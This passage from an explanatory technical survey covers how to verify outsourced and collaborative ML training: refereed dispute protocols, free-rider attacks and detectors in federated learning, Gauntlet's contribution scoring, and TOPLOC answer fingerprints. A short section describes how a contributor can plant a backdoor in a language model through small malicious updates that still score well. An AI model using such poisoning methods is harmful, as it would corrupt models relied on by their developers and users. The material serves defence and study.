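Someone can also delay the result by entering the job under many names, each with a different false result. If each dispute takes half a day and the referee handles them one at a time, 30 names can delay the result by about 15 days. The referee can instead handle all the disputes at once. The honest trainer then repeats its run at most once, hashing every step, and can answer every opponent's questions about checkpoints from that record.

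Blockchain developers have faced the same problem. In 2024, Alvarez and colleagues published BoLD, a dispute protocol for Arbitrum, which processes Ethereum transactions outside the main blockchain. BoLD replaces an older protocol that attackers could stall. It lets one honest party defend the correct result against any number of opponents, and it limits the total delay to a fixed maximum. Arun and colleagues suggest BoLD as a possible template for paying trainers who take part in disputes. Adapting it to training would require longer deadlines, since honest answers may take hours of GPU time.

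A referee can't help if all the providers submit the same false result, so the providers need to be as independent as they would be for a majority vote. Even when the results match, the client can also ask the referee to settle a few randomly chosen steps as if they were in dispute. Like other spot checks, this would probably miss a single poisoned step.

### When the referee is a smart contract

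Many of these disputes concern payments on a blockchain, where the referee could be a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* gives protocols for two or more servers with such a referee and proves them secure. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes Verde as unsuitable for direct use in a smart contract, because its referee must hold the whole program and be able to compute large matrix multiplications. Ethereum's contracts also have no built-in floating-point arithmetic, a problem that Arun and colleagues left to future work.

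One solution is to narrow the dispute until it is small enough for a contract to settle. OPML, a system the survey describes, first finds the disputed part of a program and then translates that part into the low-level instructions of a simple virtual processor. A contract can carry out one of these instructions with whole-number arithmetic.

Another approach is to avoid floating-point numbers. Agatha, an earlier system for checking models' answers, uses fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed scale. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* argues that their limited range makes them unsuitable for training. But Open-1B used 8-bit integers for most of its multiplications during training, so a contract could check many of that model's sums exactly. Other parts of the training step would still need floating-point numbers.

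Arun and colleagues write in their announcement of Verde that the referee may also be a jury of verifiers. A jury can do the arithmetic, but if it decides by vote, the client has to trust most of its members.

Yao and colleagues also settle some disputes by vote. Their protocol doesn't require bit-identical results, so the parties can't look for the first hash that differs. Instead, they divide the model's graph into several parts, pick a part where the results differ by more than the tolerance, and divide that part again, until one operation is left. The coordinator compares the difference with a theoretical limit on rounding error. If that limit is too loose to be useful, a committee re-runs the operation and votes, using tighter limits measured on real GPUs. When the committee decides, one honest trainer is therefore not enough to guarantee the right result.

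### Choosing the better of two models

A client whose order didn't fully specify the training may get different models from two honest trainers. It would then rather know which model is better. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, study this question. Their client, called the learner, has two powerful helpers, of whom at least one is honest. The learner must choose a model such that, with high probability,

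loss of the chosen model ≤ α × loss of the better model + η

Finding the right answer to a test question may be expensive. For example, when two models predict how proteins interact, checking a prediction takes a laboratory experiment. Without helpers, keeping the additive error η below 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 experiments. With helpers, it takes only one. The learner sends the helpers the test questions and compares their reports. If they disagree on any value, the learner checks one such value itself and from then on believes the helper who was right.

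The helpers can save experiments too if the learner also accepts a small relative error, α = 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, and leaving out constant factors, they compare the two models on

(1 + 1/0.1²) × 1/0.01 = 10,100

questions, but carry out only 101 experiments.

Very accurate models are harder to compare, because random questions rarely reveal the difference between a model that is wrong once in a million cases and one that is wrong twice. The learner should test only cases where the models disagree, and Canetti, Linder and Wagaman give a protocol for drawing such cases fairly with the helpers' assistance. When every wrong answer counts the same and all inputs are equally likely, the chosen model's loss is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. For other measures of loss and other distributions, the factor is 3 + ε. The learner still checks only one value itself.

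The drawback is that the helpers' work can grow exponentially with the length of the input. For inputs of 30 bits, a helper with no prior knowledge of the models may have to examine about a billion cases. Assuming certain well-known problems are as hard as computer scientists believe, the paper proves that no general method can avoid exponential work, even if the helpers can see the models' weights. Knowing something about the models in advance can reduce this work.

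Refereed learning compares only usefulness, so a model with a backdoor can win if it gives good answers on the test distribution.

### Verde's price and its use so far

Arun and colleagues put the total computing for refereed delegation with RepOps at less than ten times that of ordinary training in their FP32 benchmarks. Two trainers would use 13.6 times as much computing as one ordinary run, even with 8-bit integers, based on Donaghy and colleagues' later single-node comparison with BF16 training. Two trainers with the same type of GPU and deterministic software could use much closer to twice as much computing as one ordinary run.

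Gensyn proposes a version for training that requires less computation. One provider does the whole job, and a second repeats only one randomly chosen interval between checkpoints. With 20 intervals, the second provider repeats 5 percent of the work. If their results differ, they use the same dispute procedure as before. But cheating in a single interval goes undetected 95 percent of the time, so this version relies on large penalties and no longer guarantees a correct result.

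The only deployment Gensyn names in its post is Judge, which uses AI models to evaluate evidence and make decisions. Its first application, according to Gensyn's *Introducing Judge*, is a prediction market, where Judge decides which bets win. In April, Gensyn (2026) also launched Delphi, a platform for such markets, and said that "verifiable AI models" settle the outcomes. These uses involve running finished models, so a dispute about one run has no training steps to search and no optimizer state to store.

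The version in Gensyn's post also differs from the paper's. In the post, providers commit to every training step, combine the commitments in a second Merkle tree and find the disputed step by binary search. This saves them from re-running segments to produce more hashes, but it brings back hashing at every step, which is a lot of work for a large model.

Arun and colleagues left disputes over multi-GPU runs to future work, but the hashes published for Open-1B would make such a dispute fairly easy to settle. If a second trainer repeated the run and got a different model, a referee could compare the two lists of hashes to find the first disputed step. A referee with one H100 could then replay that step itself instead of narrowing the dispute to a single operation, provided one of the trainers sent it the state from just before the step.

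## Contributors who send updates without training

A referee can replay a disputed step of Open-1B because the training data is public. In federated learning the data is private, so the coordinator has to use what a contributor sends to judge whether they trained at all.

Contributors may be tempted to skip the training because they usually all receive the finished model. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) studies training runs shared by a few organisations, some of which may be competitors. Their contracts may require them to train, but a contract gives the coordinator no way to check that they did.

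### One round of averaging

In the most common method, federated averaging, the coordinator sends the shared model to all contributors. Each trains it on its own data for a few epochs and sends back the new weights. The coordinator then takes a weighted average:

new shared weights = (M₁/N) × weights₁ + (M₂/N) × weights₂ + …

Here M₁ is the number of examples the first contributor claims to have, and N is the total for all contributors. The coordinator can't verify these numbers, and a contributor gains influence by exaggerating. Nakamura therefore uses a plain average, which weights every contributor equally.

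Suppose ten contributors count equally and three of them return the model unchanged. Then

new shared weights = 0.7 × honest average + 0.3 × old shared weights

The model moves 70 percent as far as the honest average would take it. If the old weight is 2 and the seven honest contributors return 2.3 on average, the new weight is 2.21.

### Why doing nothing can succeed

*Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2021) proved that free-riders who return the model unchanged can still get the model that the honest contributors would have produced without them. Unchanged copies slow the shared model's training but don't change its direction.

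Suppose honest training halves the distance to the best weights in each round. With three free-riders in ten, each round leaves 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65 of the distance. Cutting the distance to 1 percent of its starting value then takes 11 rounds instead of 7. With nine free-riders in ten, it takes 90 rounds.

The proof assumes that at least one contributor is honest and that training would converge without the free-riders. It also assumes that each contributor's loss is roughly bowl-shaped near its lowest point, and that the randomness of the batches acts like normally distributed noise. The result applies to the average over many runs. A single run can deviate somewhat from that average, and by more when the free-riders claim to have a larger share of the examples.

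The loss of a deep network isn't convex, so the experiments matter as much as the proof. Fraboni and colleagues trained models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the works of Shakespeare with five honest contributors, and added one, five or 45 free-riders. With five free-riders, the loss fell only slightly more slowly. With 45, training was too slow to converge in a reasonable number of rounds, but the final accuracy was similar because accuracy had levelled off early.

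### What a free-rider can send

A coordinator can easily spot an unchanged model, so free-riders disguise their updates. Suppose the shared weight was 2.10 in the last round and is 2.18 now.

| What the free-rider sends | Weight it returns |
|---|---|
| The model unchanged | 2.18 |
| The model plus noise that shrinks over time | 2.18 plus a small random number |
| A random update | 2.18 plus a number between −R and R |
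| The shared model's last change | 2.18 + 0.08 = 2.26 |
| The last change plus noise | 2.26 plus a small random number |
| A stale update of its own | 2.18 plus its honest change from an earlier round |

The noise has to shrink because honest updates usually get smaller as the model improves. Fraboni and colleagues estimated the noise's initial size from the first change in the shared model, then divided that by a power of the round number. In one version, the noise in round 50 is a fiftieth of what it was in round 1. A free-rider who sends random updates has to guess a suitable range R.

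The shared model's last change makes a better disguise, since it is the average of everyone's updates from the previous round. It also does less harm than an unchanged model. If three contributors in ten send it, the shared model moves by

0.7 × honest average update + 0.3 × last change

which is the formula for momentum. If the honest average stays about the same from round to round, the model soon moves the full distance again, so its accuracy gives the coordinator little reason for suspicion. The weakness is that several free-riders would send identical updates, which is why they add noise.

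Only a contributor that has trained before can resend an update of its own. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) separates anonymous free-riders, who have no data or computing power, from selfish ones, who have both but withhold them. Nakamura makes a distinction that is more useful for detection, between static free-riders, who never train, and dynamic ones, who train honestly at first and then stop, perhaps because their budget or priorities change. Dynamic free-riders may also train honestly again in some rounds.

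### Why tests for outliers miss them

Most defences for federated learning target contributors who try to damage the model, so they reject updates that are far from the others. A free-rider's update can be closer to the honest updates than the honest updates are to one another.

Suppose the average honest update has length 3, and each honest update differs from it by a distance of 4, in a direction perpendicular to the average and to the other updates' differences. By Pythagoras, each honest update has length 5, and any two are about 5.7 apart. An update of length 0, which leaves the model unchanged, is 5 away from each honest update. If the average has hardly changed since the last round, a free-rider who resends that round's change to the shared model is only 4 away from each. Krum, a defence that picks the update closest to its neighbours, would tend to pick the free-rider's.

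However, the fake is too short, with length 3 instead of 5. A free-rider can correct this by adding noise of length 4 in a random direction. The fake then has length 5 and lies about 5.7 from every honest update, as an honest update would. To catch it, the coordinator has to check which weights changed as well as how far the update lies from the others.

### The first detector

Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, trained a two-layer network on MNIST with 100 contributors, one of them a free-rider. They first tried to detect it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each update and then tries to rebuild it, and treated badly rebuilt updates as suspicious. When the free-rider sent random values within ±0.0001, the autoencoder rebuilt that update better than any honest one, so this method rated the free-rider the least suspicious contributor.

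An existing method, DAGMM, also uses the compressed form of the update and the angle between the original and rebuilt versions. It caught the random updates but missed the last change plus noise. Early in training, it also missed the last change without noise if the coordinator applied only a small part of each average update, which made the fake much smaller than honest updates. Lin and colleagues added the standard deviation of the update's values as another input and named the result STD-DAGMM. In their tests on rounds 5 and 80, it gave the free-rider the highest score under all these attacks.

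The detection method did less well when 20 of the 100 contributors were free-riders who sent the last change plus noise. No threshold separated them completely from the honest contributors, so catching all 20 meant flagging some honest ones too. Lin and colleagues measured how well the scores separated the two groups but gave no detection or false-alarm rate for a fixed threshold.

### Counting which weights change

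*Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack From the Perspective of Model Weight* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes WEF-Defense, a method that asks contributors for more information. Each contributor keeps a counter for every weight in the model's second-to-last layer and, after each pass of local training, raises the counter of every weight that changed by more than the layer's average. For example, if four weights change by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.15, the average is 0.05, so only the fourth counter goes up. Training on real data changes some weights repeatedly and hardly changes others, and this pattern is hard to fake.

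The coordinator compares the counters by distance, angle and average, and adds up how far each contributor deviates from the rest. It then puts the suspects in a separate group with its own shared model, so they no longer benefit from the honest contributors' work.

Chen and colleagues tested WEF-Defense on three image datasets and two tables of personal data, with one, three, five or nine free-riders among ten contributors. They report that their threshold separated all free-riders from all honest contributors. It took one round to detect free-riders who sent random updates or noise, and three to detect those who sent the shared model's last change. On CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data, three free-riders who sent the last change got a model with 85 percent accuracy under ordinary averaging and 20 percent under WEF-Defense. On a bank's marketing data, where guessing gives 50 percent accuracy,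 they still got a model with 70 percent accuracy under WEF-Defense. The defense made each round 24 percent longer on average.

Another test used an adaptive free-rider, who adds noise to the last change in each pass to imitate honest contributors' counters. This free-rider got at most 36 percent accuracy on the image datasets, about the same as without the extra disguise.

The method has two weaknesses. The coordinator relies on counters that the free-rider itself fills in. Also, the threshold is always the largest deviation minus 0.05, so the rule flags at least one contributor in every round, even if all of them are honest. With ten honest contributors, the false-alarm rate is at least 10 percent.

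### Contributors who start honestly and then stop

WEF-Defense adds up the counters from all rounds, so a contributor's early honest work can hide its later free-riding. Nakamura had three of ten contributors stop training after two honest rounds and measured detection with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of accused contributors who are guilty, and recall is the share of guilty ones who are caught. A perfect detector scores 1. On MNIST, WEF-Defense scored 0.17 to 0.41. Using only the current round's counters often helped, but it did not reliably help against free-riders who sent the last change.

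Nakamura then designed a stronger attack. The free-rider divides the shared model's last change into as many parts as there are passes of local training, adds a little noise to each part, and updates its counters after each part. The counters then take a range of values, as honest ones do, whereas a fake update made in a single step leaves every counter at either zero or the maximum.

The coordinator also has the last two shared models, so Nakamura's defence, S2-WEF, computes the counters that a free-rider would get from the difference between them and measures how closely each contributor's counters match these. It also measures how far contributors deviate from one another, as WEF-Defense does, to catch random updates and noise. If the two scores divide the contributors into clearly separate groups, it accuses the more unusual group, but only if at least half of that group's members exceed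 the threshold for one of the scores.

The table gives F1 scores when one of ten contributors stops training after two rounds and sends the shared model's last change. "Uneven" means contributors hold different mixtures of classes.

| Dataset | Distribution of data | STD-DAGMM | WEF counters, current round only | S2-WEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Even | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Adult (census data) | Even | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
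| CIFAR-10 | Even | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uneven | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | Uneven | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The zero probably means that honest contributors with unusual data deviated more than the free-rider did. STD-DAGMM may have been at a disadvantage because it was trained beforehand on honest updates from a different distribution of the data.

S2-WEF averaged at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 combinations of dataset, distribution and attack, and 0.86 in the other. Nakamura also varied the share of free-riders from 10 to 40 percent, using the stronger attack on uneven data. S2-WEF caught every free-rider except on the census data at 40 percent, where it caught 97 percent. It also worked when a different contributor cheated in each round.

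A free-rider can respond by adding more noise, so that its counters no longer match the simulated ones, but it then deviates more from the honest contributors. A more promising response is to train honestly for a while, learn what its own counters look like, and invent similar ones later. Nakamura leaves this attack to future work and suggests choosing the layer at random, so that the free-rider would have to learn the patterns of many layers.

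S2-WEF assumes that most contributors are honest. It also compares every pair of contributors, so it suits small groups best. Ten contributors form 45 pairs, but 10,000 phones would form about 50 million.

### Checking for traces of training

A coordinator can also test whether a contributor's model has learned something that only training could have taught it. In one test from *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024), the coordinator sends every contributor 100 labelled examples, called canaries, in each round. Contributors train on the canaries after training on their own data. The coordinator then measures each returned model's loss on the canaries and suspects the contributors whose models' losses differ most from the average.

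Recasens and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 8 or 100 contributors. When the free-riders sent the model with added noise, the canary test's detection score on evenly distributed data rose from 0.60 with one pass over the canaries to 0.88 with three and 0.99 with five.

A selfish free-rider can train on the canaries and skip everything else. In the default setting, an honest contributor trains on 4,000 of its own examples once and 100 canaries three times, or 4,300 examples counting repeats. The free-rider trains on only 300, about 7 percent of the work, and its model still learns exactly what the test measures. By default, Recasens and colleagues assume that free-riders lack the computing power for this.

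They also propose a test without canaries, which uses the changes in the model's last layer to estimate the mix of classes in each contributor's data. Honest contributors' mixes should vary by about the same amount between rounds, while a free-rider's tends to vary by a different amount and to look like the group's average or an even mix of all classes. With 100 contributors, this test takes the coordinator 0.3 seconds per round, compared with 2.6 for measuring the loss on canaries and 16.6 for STD-DAGMM.

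Some free-riders do train, but on much less data than they claim. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) considers a free-rider that duplicates a few examples until its dataset is as large as everyone else's. The paper scores contributors by the entropy of their gradients, which is low when an update contains few independent patterns. When one of five contributors was such a free-rider, detection was accurate in the middle and later parts of training but weaker at the start, with occasional false alarms. A coordinator with its own test data can also score an update by its effect on the loss.

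### Honest contributors who look like free-riders

Returning the model unchanged doesn't prove fraud. In the one-weight model, if the shared weight is 2 and a contributor's only example is input 1 with correct output 2, the gradient is zero. Honest training then returns the same weight. Real contributors rarely return exactly the same weights, but those whose data the model already fits send very small updates.

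Contributors with unusual data have the opposite problem, because their updates differ from everyone else's. A hospital that specialises in a rare disease will change different weights from a general hospital. Chen and colleagues found a narrower range of workable thresholds when data was unevenly distributed. They suspect that some honest contributors with poor data add little more to the model than free-riders do. But a hospital with rare cases may have the data that the others lack.

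In Nakamura's results, S2-WEF wrongly flagged 8.8 percent of contributors per round on the census data and 9.7 percent on CIFAR-10 when there were no free-riders. When one contributor in ten was a free-rider, the false-alarm rates implied by its precision were only about 1 and 0.4 percent. This is probably because the method compares contributors with one another. A free-rider stands out enough to make the honest contributors look alike, but when there is none, the most unusual honest contributor stands out.

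At a false-alarm rate of 9.7 percent, a group of ten honest contributors loses about one update per round, and each contributor is falsely accused about eight times in 80 rounds. A coordinator that expelled contributors after one accusation would soon expel everyone. Requiring five accusations in ten rounds would reduce an honest contributor's risk of expulsion to about 0.16 percent if false alarms were independent and occurred 10 percent of the time. But they aren't independent, since a contributor with unusual data has the same data in every round. In one of Nakamura's five runs with noise attacks on the census data, an honest contributor's counters resembled the simulated attack, which accounted for most of the drop to 0.86.

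S2-WEF limits the harm by excluding a suspect's update from the current round only. This changed the final accuracy by at most about one percentage point. But everyone still receives the shared model, so a free-rider caught in every round loses nothing. Withholding the model would punish free-riders, but also honest contributors whom the method wrongly accuses.

### What privacy tools hide

Updates can reveal some of the private data behind them, as the test that estimates a contributor's classes shows. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, which lets the coordinator see only the sum of the updates. For example, two contributors with updates of 0.3 and 0.1 can agree on a secret random number, say 5.2. The first adds it and sends 5.5, and the second subtracts it and sends −5.1. The coordinator can recover only the sum of the two updates, 0.4.

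Hiding individual updates from the coordinator defeats any detector that inspects them. The coordinator could still collect WEF counters separately, but it couldn't confirm that they match the hidden updates. Chen and colleagues consider the counters harmless to privacy, but like the updates, they reveal which weights a contributor's data changed.

A compromise is to reveal only the sums of updates from small overlapping groups. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with five contributors, where one group contains contributors 1, 2 and 4 and the other contains 2, 3 and 5. If only the first group's sum looks suspicious, the culprit is probably 1 or 4. Each contributor's update is hidden in a sum of three updates instead of five. The groups must be chosen carefully, because a coordinator who knows the sum for contributors 1, 2 and 3 and the sum for contributors 1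 and 2 can subtract to get contributor 3's update.

Xhemrishi and colleagues tested their method against contributors who mislabel their data. Free-riders would probably be harder to find this way, because a fake update close to the average hardly changes a group's sum. If every group contains a dishonest contributor, the method flags every contributor.

Contributors who use differential privacy add noise to their updates to protect their data, which makes honest updates look more like those of free-riders who add noise as a disguise. Recasens and colleagues found that this weakens tests for traces of training, though their class-based test still worked.

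In one case, privacy measures made free-riders easier to catch. Lin and colleagues let each contributor join only some of the rounds, chosen at random, which makes it harder to tell whose data influenced the model. A free-rider who joins every tenth round sees only every tenth model. If it submits the difference between the last two models it saw, that fake update covers ten rounds of training and is far too large. Both DAGMM and STD-DAGMM caught all 20 free-riders among the participants. A free-rider could divide the difference by ten, but the ones in this test apparently didn't, since their fake updates were much larger than honest ones.

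Contributors could avoid the conflict by proving cryptographically that they trained on their private data, but that takes far more computation. Recasens and colleagues suggest using two servers, one that holds the contributors' identities and another that checks the updates for fakes without access to names. Contributors then have to trust that the two servers won't combine their information. But to exclude a free-rider, the first server has to identify who sent the fake.

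## Scoring contributions in open training runs

When strangers train a model together on public data, a verifier can apply each update to a copy of the model and measure whether the model improves. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe a scoring system called Gauntlet that works this way. They used it to train a language model with 1.2 billion weights on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own currency.

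Verde and proof-of-learning check whether a trainer carried out a prescribed computation. Lidin and colleagues deliberately don't prescribe one, because their contributors may process more data than they have to or find better settings, and an exact check would reject those improvements.

### Quick checks

At the end of each training round, contributors have a short period to upload their updates to cloud storage that everyone can read. The verifier penalises missing, early, late and badly formatted updates.

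It also checks whether the contributor has the current model. Each contributor sends two weights from every block of weights in its copy, and the verifier computes

sync score = average difference from the verifier's own weights / learning rate

In this run, the program keeps only the sign of the combined update, so each round moves a weight up or down by exactly the learning rate. The score is therefore roughly the number of rounds by which the contributor is out of sync. With a learning rate of 0.001 and an average difference of 0.004, the score is 4, above the limit of 3. Anyone who downloads the latest model can pass this check without training.

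### Scoring the change in loss

The main test uses a scaled-down version of the update:

loss score = loss before the update − loss after it

To measure this, the verifier only has to run the model on a small random sample of training data, while the standard program trains on about 400,000 tokens per contributor per round. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, verifiers tested five contributors per round.

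Loss scores vary a lot from one round to the next, even for a contributor that does the same work each time. Gauntlet therefore ranks the contributors it tests in each round and uses OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, to turn those rankings into long-term ratings. In simulations, a contributor that processed 800,000 tokens per round soon had a higher rating than one that processed 400,000. A contributor whose model was three rounds behind fell in the ratings.

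A copied update would score as well as the original, so each contributor also gets its own portion of data to train on. The verifier computes a second loss score on that portion. If it is higher than the score on random data, the contributor gets +1 for the round, and otherwise −1. These results go into a running average:

new average = γ × old average + (1 − γ) × result

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the average changes. Contributors who train on their assigned data should end up well above zero, and those who ignore it should stay near zero. Each failed quick check multiplies the average by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to 24 percent of its value. (If the average is negative, the same rule raises it.)

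The contributor's final score is this average times its rating, and its payment depends on how far it is above the lowest score:

share of payment = (score − lowest score)² / sum of these squares for all contributors

The square makes it more profitable to run one strong account than several weak ones. Updates from the 15 highest-scoring contributors go into the model with equal weight.

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the round, the model's loss is 2.500 on all data. The honest contributor trains on all its assigned data, and the lazy contributor trains on a small part of its own. The copier uploads the honest contributor's update as its own.

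| | Honest | Lazy | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on random data after the update | 2.490 | 2.497 | 2.490 |
| Loss on own assigned data after the update | 2.484 | 2.496 | 2.491 |
| Loss score on random data | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Loss score on assigned data | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Result for this round | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Average after many rounds | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Rating | 30 | 15 | 30 |
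| Final score | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Share of payment | 94% | 6% | 0% |

The copier's rating is as good as the honest contributor's, but it scores +1 on assigned data about as often as −1, so its average score there is about zero. The lazy contributor usually passes the test on assigned data and loses money mainly because its rating is low.

The payment formula can pay a contributor that does no work. Suppose a fourth contributor also ignores its assigned data, and bad luck has pushed its average down to −0.3. With a rating of 30, its score is −9. The copier is now nine points above the lowest score, so it gets about 6 percent of the payment.

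The run lasted 20,000 rounds. The finished model scored 51.0 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, as did a model that Lidin and colleagues trained conventionally for comparison. The two models scored within half a point of each other on two other benchmarks. But the comparison doesn't show how efficient the open run was, because nobody knows how much data its contributors used. Lidin and colleagues estimate 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model.

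### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same team then used Gauntlet for a much larger model, with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 contributors took part, each with at least eight B200 GPUs. Each contributor trained for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, before sending an update. It sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, at two bits each, which made the update over 146 times smaller. Exchanging updates took about 70 seconds per round.

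The verifier again compared loss scores on assigned and random data and ran quick checks. It also scaled updates relative to their median size so that nobody could dominate a round by sending a very large one.

On average, 24.4 contributors submitted an update in each round and 16.9 had theirs included in the model. The other 7.5, or 31 percent, included honest contributors, because each round had room for only 20 updates. That limit alone would exclude at least 4.4 updates per round on average. The team set the rewards to attract more contributors than it needed, so that others could replace those who dropped out. Lidin and colleagues also mention failed checks, poor quality and suspected copying as reasons for rejection, but don't say how many updates were rejected for each.

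The table compares the model with K2 and Llama 2, which were trained in conventional data centres, and with INTELLECT-1, an earlier model that approved contributors trained over the internet. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | Llama 2 (70B) | INTELLECT-1 (10B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
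| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |

These results show that an open run can produce a sound model of this size, although the models also differ in their data and training methods. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it might be a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

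### What a loss score misses

A loss score measures how useful a contribution is, so a contributor with better data or settings can earn more with less work. This is intended, but the score also encourages contributors to aim for an immediate drop in loss. During the first half of the 1.2-billion-weight run, the loss fell faster than in the conventional run. Lidin and colleagues suspect that contributors used more data or tuned their settings for quick gains. By the end, the benchmark results no longer showed an advantage.

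The scores should also become less reliable late in training, when each update improves the model only slightly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an honest contributor's loss score averages 0.006 higher on assigned data than on random data, and that the random variation in this difference is also about 0.006. The contributor then gets +1 in 84 percent of tests, and its average score is 0.68. If the advantage shrinks to 0.001 and the variation stays the same, it gets +1 in only 57 percent of tests, and its average falls to 0.13. The verifier would need around 230 tests of that contributor to distinguish this average from zero with reasonable confidence. With 25 contributors and five tests per round, testing each contributor that many times would take more than 1,000 rounds.

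Gauntlet reduces the noise by testing updates at a smaller step size and averaging over many rounds. These measures also mean that a contributor's score takes longer to fall after it stops training. The evidence that the ratings work comes from simulations with three contributors, which don't show how well the ratings work at the end of a long run.

A contributor could also train on the data that the verifier will use for scoring. The verifier can prevent this by choosing the random data after the upload deadline. Contributors know their assigned data in advance and could train on it many times, but this would probably make the update less useful on other data and lower their rating.

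### Copying and committing

Gauntlet's contributors can read each other's uploads before the deadline, so a copier can wait for someone else to finish and submit the same file. Templar Research's *checkpoint one* points out that cloud storage gives every upload a public timestamp. The timestamps show which of two identical files came later, but a copier can avoid an exact match by changing a few values.

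A commit-then-reveal step, like the one for providers hired to do the same job, would prevent this kind of copying. Contributors would publish a hash of their update before the deadline and upload the update itself only afterwards. Each hash would also cover the contributor's name and a secret random number, so a copier couldn't reuse someone else's hash. Gauntlet relies on assigned data instead, although exchanging hashes would add little time to a round that lasts over 20 minutes.

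Committing first doesn't stop someone with two accounts from submitting the same update twice with different random numbers, or contributors from resending an update from an earlier round, as free-riders do in federated learning. Both cases still require the test on assigned data.

Verifiers may copy too. Bittensor (2024) reports that some of its validators skip the evaluation, copy other validators' scores and get the same reward or more. This is another case of the verifier's dilemma. Commit-then-reveal would also help here, since validators couldn't see each other's scores before submitting their own.

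Contributors also have to trust whoever runs the scoring. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, the verifier with the largest deposit supplied the list of contributors whose updates counted. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reports that Covenant AI, the company behind the 72-billion-weight model, left Bittensor in April 2026 and alleged that a co-founder of the network still had authority over it.

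### Small harmful changes

A malicious contributor can train honestly and add a small change that plants a backdoor. The update still lowers the loss, so it earns a good score. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet can miss malicious behaviour and that a single bad update can do damage before the score falls. They scale all updates to the same size, which limits each of the 15 contributors to a fifteenth of the total. But the program then keeps only the sign of the total for each weight, so a small contribution can still decide which way a weight moves when the other contributions nearly cancel out.

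In runs that split the model's layers among contributors, *SENTINEL* keeps running averages of the values passed between layers and flags contributors who deviate from them. Across more than 75 attack set-ups, it was better at catching attacks that raised the loss more, and weak attacks sometimes went undetected. It therefore protects better against sabotage than against backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes how a contributor who holds only a middle section of the model, and never sees the text, can plant a backdoor during fine-tuning.

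*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, July 2026) describes an open run in which 330 machines helped train a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The organisers limit what contributors can do instead of scoring their updates. They check each contributor's software package, and only their own machines hold the first and last layers and average the weights. However, each contributor's influence on the average is proportional to the number of examples its software reports, so the design depends on the software being genuine. A contributor with full control of a machine may be able to fake the software check.

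A verifier could look for small changes by repeating a contributor's training on its assigned data. This would require fixed settings and reproducible arithmetic, so contributors could no longer improve on the standard program, which Gauntlet allows.

### Checking generated answers

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and learns from their scores. Strangers can do the generation, which takes most of the computing and is easier to check than training. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion weights on their own cluster and let strangers generate the answers. Generation used about 4.5 times as much computing as training.

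A contributor could save money by generating answers with a smaller model. To detect this, Jaghouar and colleagues used a fingerprint of the model's internal activity from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). For every token, the last layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. At every 32nd token, the contributor's program takes the 128 largest and packs them into 258 bytes. Storing the full lists for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes. The program uses the largest numbers because rounding differences between GPUs affect them least.

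The verifier runs the correct model on the finished answer and compares the results with the fingerprint. This is much faster than generating the answer, because a model writes one token at a time and has to read all its weights from memory for each one. To write 1,000 tokens, it reads the weights about 1,000 times. The verifier already has all the tokens, so it can process them together and read the weights once. Jaghouar and colleagues report that checking is up to 100 times faster than generating, and that making the fingerprints slows generation by only about 1 percent.

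Ong and colleagues reject a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in their exponent (the power of two), or if the remaining digits differ too much on average. They measured these differences:

| What they compared | Powers of two that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different GPUs or software | at most 28 |
| Same model with a hidden extra instruction | at least 67 |
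| Different model | at least 125 |

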